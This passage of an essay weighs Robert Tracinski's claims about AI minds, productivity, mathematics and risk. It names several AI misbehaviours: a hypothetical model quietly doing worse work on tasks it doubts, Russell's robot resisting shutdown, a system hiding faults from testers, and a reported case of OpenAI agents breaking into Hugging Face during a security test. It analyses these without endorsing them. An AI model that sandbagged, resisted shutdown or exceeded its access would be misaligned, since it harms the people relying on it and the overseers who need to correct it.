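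Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough to produce consciousness. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, so the same program can run on many machines. Seth finds no such separation in a brain. A single neuron sends signals while it also maintains and rebuilds itself, and the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons fire apparently to clear away waste from their own metabolism. If nobody can separate what a brain does from what it is, there is less reason to think that its essential function is to run an algorithm. An algorithm is also the same whether a step takes a microsecond or a million years, but a living thing has to hold off decay continuously. This applies Tracinski's point about survival to a single cell.

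The philosopher David Chalmers makes the main opposing argument. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that work in exactly the same way. The person would behave as before, and it seems odd to suppose that experience would fade out along the way, so the material apparently doesn't matter. Seth replies that the argument fails at the first step, because a perfect substitute for one of those waste-clearing neurons would need its own metabolism, and silicon is unsuitable for that.

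A defender of Chalmers can answer that the substitute only has to send the right signals at the right moments. A chip could calculate when a neuron would fire to clear its waste without having any waste to clear. Seth would then need a reason to think that the waste itself matters to experience. Aeroplanes fly without the living tissue of a bird's wing, though the comparison isn't decisive, because anyone can see whether an aeroplane is flying, while there is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences. Seth says only that functionalism may be wrong.

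Seth's view also doesn't fully support Tracinski's case. Seth associates intelligence with doing and consciousness with being, and he grants that AI systems can reasonably be said to have some form of intelligence. He objects to saying that chatbots "hallucinate", because human hallucinations are experiences, and prefers "confabulate", which means making things up without realising it. If he is right, a machine could check its work and decline to guess without having any experiences.

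### Whether machines want things

Tracinski said that machines "won't want anything". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton disagrees and thinks a machine can acquire the will to survive, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026).

Behaviour alone would not settle whether a model wants anything. Suppose a model did worse work, without saying so, on tasks about which it had expressed ethical doubts. The comparison to a stone would fit badly, because the quality of the work would vary with its apparent purpose, and anyone predicting the model's behaviour would be wise to treat that as a preference. But the pattern would not establish that the doubts caused the drop, and training can produce a steady tendency with no feeling behind it. Nor would the model have a life to protect, which is what Tracinski means by a stake. He would probably blame the programmers,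 as he did when the chatbots of 2023 behaved erratically. He might be right about where the tendency came from, but people who relied on the model's work would still have to deal with it, whether or not it counted as wanting.

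## A useful tool that will not rebel: his forecasts and the record

Tracinski never thought a machine needed a mind to be useful. In 2021 he defined artificial intelligence as getting a machine to do anything that would otherwise take human intelligence, and pointed out that a pocket calculator qualifies. The only intelligence in a calculator, he said, belongs to the person who designed and programmed its circuits.

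Rand had similarly called machines in general a frozen form of human intelligence. Somebody works out how to do a task and builds the answer into a device, which then does the task without further thought. Tracinski extended the comparison when he spoke to Schofield and Lindeskog, saying that AI promises human intelligence in liquid form, which takes the shape of whatever container you pour it into. His example is a press that puts one groove in a part. If the customer wants two grooves, an engineer has to redesign the press. Tracinski expects that people will eventually ask for two grooves and the machine will redesign itself.

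He had already sketched the history behind this idea at a conference, in The Atlas Society's *GALA 2022 Objectivism & Technological Trends Panel* (2023). An early power loom did one job, while a computer-controlled cutter can make any shape that someone programs into it. He thought the next stage would be a machine that writes its own code and learns new tasks. He suggested that AI could be a "general purpose technology", one that changes the whole economy. The most recent one on the list he was using was electrification, about a century ago.

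The comparison describes AI's flexibility well, but it doesn't settle whose intelligence is at work. In a frozen machine such as a loom, the intelligence is the designer's, because the designer understood the loom. With a liquid machine, though, nobody has worked out the two-groove press before the machine does. Tracinski could say that the intelligence is still human because the model learned from what engineers wrote, but "human intelligence" would then have to include results that no human had reached.

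### Search and programming

Tracinski's ideal for search was the computer in *Star Trek*, which answers the captain's spoken questions almost immediately with clear, concise and correct answers. In early 2023, he said that chatbots gave concise answers that might not be correct. The best models now invent far fewer answers, but they still invent some. The *Star Trek* computer's answers rarely need checking, so by that standard his forecast has come only partly true.

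He thought liquid intelligence had come closest to working in programming. A programmer could describe a routine in plain English and Copilot, a coding assistant from the software platform GitHub, would write it. Programmers could already do twice as much in the same time, he said, and later versions might let them do three or ten times as much. They would still have to test the code and make sure it did the right thing.

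"Twice" was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 professional programmers to write a simple web server and gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. Those with the tool took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161, a ratio of about 2.3. That is a time saving of 56%, with a margin of error from 21% to 89%. The task was small and self-contained, with no existing code to understand, and most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

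A later experiment in a more demanding setting found the opposite. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems independently, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With AI they took 19% longer. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. This is a reason to be wary of productivity figures based on programmers' own estimates.

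The tools have changed a lot since then. METR also estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person. *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, a newsletter from early 2026, reported 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. It called the results very noisy, but put the current doubling time at three or four months at most.

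Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The engineers increasingly direct and review the work and write less of it line by line, which is close to the job Tracinski described.

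Producing 45 times as much code doesn't mean getting 45 times as much work done, though. Extra code can be padding or an experiment that is soon thrown away, and someone has to maintain whatever is kept. Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. If a tool makes a share p of the job k times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/k). If writing code takes half of a programmer's time and becomes 45 times faster, that factor is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/45), so the whole job gets just under twice as fast.

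The same formula shows a difficulty with Tracinski's forecast. If checking takes a tenth of the time the whole job used to take, and people keep checking at the old speed, output can't rise more than tenfold, however fast the machine writes. To reach tenfold, programmers have to check less or let machines do some of the checking.

Tracinski expected programmers and most other workers to keep their jobs. In 2021 he described how he had challenged people on Twitter to name one job that automation had ended. Someone suggested sawyers, who used to cut logs by hand, but Tracinski had recently spoken to one who drives around with a mobile sawmill. Typesetters, he said, have become web designers. These are good examples of occupations surviving, but they don't show how many people still work in them, and an occupation can survive even after nearly all of its jobs are lost.

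### What machines will never do

Tracinski told Schofield and Lindeskog that human minds can do things "that machines are never going to be able to do". He gave no list, which makes the claim hard to test. He came closest to giving one on the 2022 panel, where he said that AI would take over the drudgery while people did the conceptual thinking, decided what the AI should do and why, and set the overall plan. He also counted creativity among the "uniquely human faculties".

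On the same panel he warned against trying to predict the future. He recalled that people had promised self-driving cars by 2018, and that a lobbyist who later joined the Clinton administration had urged Congress to put massive funding into cold fusion, which turned out not to work. He would probably say that his "never" is a different sort of claim because it rests on what a machine is, not on how fast engineers make progress, but a single counterexample would still refute it.

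Research mathematics is a reasonable place to look for one. It uses concepts many steps removed from anything a person can point to, and a new proof usually needs a new idea. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. His hypothesis says that wherever the function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set of points, the real part of s is 1/2.

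This matters because the zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. For a million, it gives about 78,628. The true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any x above 2,657 is less than √x × ln x/(8π), which is about 550 for a million. Computers had checked a vast number of zeros without finding an exception, but they could never check them all.

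On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

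The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, ran his own computer checks and confirmed both results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). He also confirmed a second version, posted on 25 November, which proves the same theorem in only 76,000 lines. That is less than half a percent of the original length, so lines of code are a poor measure of the work involved.

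Alpöge's role partly fits the division of labour that Tracinski described, since a person steered and the machine did a great deal of the work. But if a professional mathematician could not keep up with what Claude did near the end, that work was not drudgery. The phrase "human intelligence in liquid form" does not fit easily either. Claude learned its mathematics from what people had written, but none of those people had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

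In other cases people steered much less. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

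Tracinski could still reply that mathematics is a special case, which is a better argument than insisting that the proofs are not creative. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can supply the "power of no" that he says machines lack. It rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a thousand bad attempts by a model waste only time. Few questions in business, politics or ordinary life can be checked this way.

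Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give this reply some support in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. However, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so they are not sceptics of Tracinski's kind. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A gap between the two kinds of task also does not justify "never", because AI can improve at open-ended tasks as well.

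AI research is somewhere between the two, since a program can score a new model but somebody has to decide what to try. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. METR, which had access to internal data, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

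Tracinski predicted something like this in his example of the press that redesigns itself. He did not predict that AI would start to take the lead, a role he left to people. His latest known statement on the subject is the September 2024 piece, in which he stood by the 2023 essay. It predates all these results, so his view of them is unknown.

### Whether a machine without a will can rebel

At the 2022 panel, an audience member asked what would stop a learning machine from learning to destroy. The philosopher Stephen Hicks answered that it depends on the values people build into it. He compared this to Arnold Schwarzenegger's strength, which is good or bad news depending on whether Schwarzenegger is a good guy. Tracinski partly disagreed. He blamed Hollywood for teaching people to expect the Terminator or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He said a robot will be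 a tool because it has no needs and no will of its own, and that people should worry about the motives of those who develop and use it, as with any other technology.

A machine without a will cannot rebel, almost by definition, if rebelling means resenting a master. But it doesn't follow that the danger comes only from people with bad motives. A chess program has no desire to win, but it will still take your queen and block your escapes, because it picks moves according to whether they lead to a won game. A system that picked real-world actions the same way could do harm in reaching its result, whether or not it felt anything.

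Tracinski also said that it makes no difference to a computer whether it is on or off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers this point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to prevent that. The example shows that a robot could resist being switched off without any instinct for survival, but not how likely this is, since engineers may be able to build robots that reliably stop when told to.

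Tracinski concedes more here than he seems to notice. He told Schofield and Lindeskog that an AI program can "go off the rails", which he blamed on programmers who made mistakes or left out guardrails, or on users trying to make it fail. Many people who fear AI worry about the same thing on a larger scale. The writer Scott Alexander, for example, believes a machine can have goals its builders did not intend, and puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25 to 30%. The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed such numbers as "moods with decimal points". When Robbins has Rand judge their quarrel, Rand sides with Pinker on the numbers but is willing to grant, at least for argument's sake, Alexander's claim about unintended goals.

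MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking part in a security test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tracinski could say, without contradicting anything he has written, that the agents had no will and that the people who built and tested them made mistakes, but this would not have made the break-in much less serious for Hugging Face.

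His argument about responsibility is stronger. If people talk about a machine as a rebel, its makers can present themselves as its victims, whereas his view keeps the blame on the company. But his optimism depends on mistakes doing little harm. He approved of releasing ChatGPT because millions of users would find its faults and the makers would then fix them. That is a sensible way to deal with invented footnotes, which do limited damage and are easy to spot, but not with a system whose first serious failure did lasting harm, or one that hid its faults from its testers.

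### "The AI Doomsday Cult"

Tracinski's 2024 piece says little about any of this, because it is mainly about people who are afraid of AI. It draws on a long overview of Leverage Research, which described its work as research on psychology and human behaviour. According to the passages Tracinski quotes, members understood that they were signing up as guinea pigs for experiments on their own beliefs and group dynamics. Zoe Curzi, who belonged to the group from 2017 to 2019, wrote in 2021 of "narrative warfare, gaslighting, and reality distortion" and of months of near constant terror. Another account says that the group planned to build power and take over American or world government, and believed that only it could save the world.

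Tracinski argues that no genuine psychologist experiments on the members of his own organisation, because insiders already know what result the leaders want. He says an organisation that puts its members under intense psychological pressure from above is a cult. This is a persuasive criticism of Leverage if the allegations are true, but its connection with AI is weaker. The overview treats Leverage as an "AI doomer" cult, but what Tracinski quotes about the group's own work concerns the human mind and political power, not machines.

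His larger target is Effective Altruism. The overview accuses the movement of "Bait-and-Switch" recruitment, attracting people with the cause of global poverty and then leading them to fear that AI would exterminate humanity. Tracinski adds a moral argument from Rand, that the movement is utilitarianism under a new name and encourages people to sacrifice actual individuals to a supposed total of welfare. He thinks people who believe they should live for others are easy to exploit, and he offers the fraud at Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX as another example.

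A defender of the movement would say that donating to prevent malaria does not require anyone to surrender their judgement, and that groups of every moral outlook have fraudsters. But even if Tracinski is right about all of it, including the dishonest recruiting and the offshoot that mistreated its members, the movement's warning about AI could still be true, just as a charity can mislead its donors about a disease that is killing people. Checking the warning requires examining the machines and the arguments.

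Tracinski would surely insist on this if the target were his own side. The economist Murray Rothbard, who once belonged to Rand's circle, called it a cult in *The Sociology of the Ayn Rand Cult* (1972), and no Objectivist thinks this refutes her theory of concepts.

A group's conduct matters to people who believe a warning only because the group gave it. If Effective Altruists hid their real priorities, those people should trust them less. But Geoffrey Hinton came to his fears after a career building neural networks, and nothing that happened at Leverage Research affects whether he is right.
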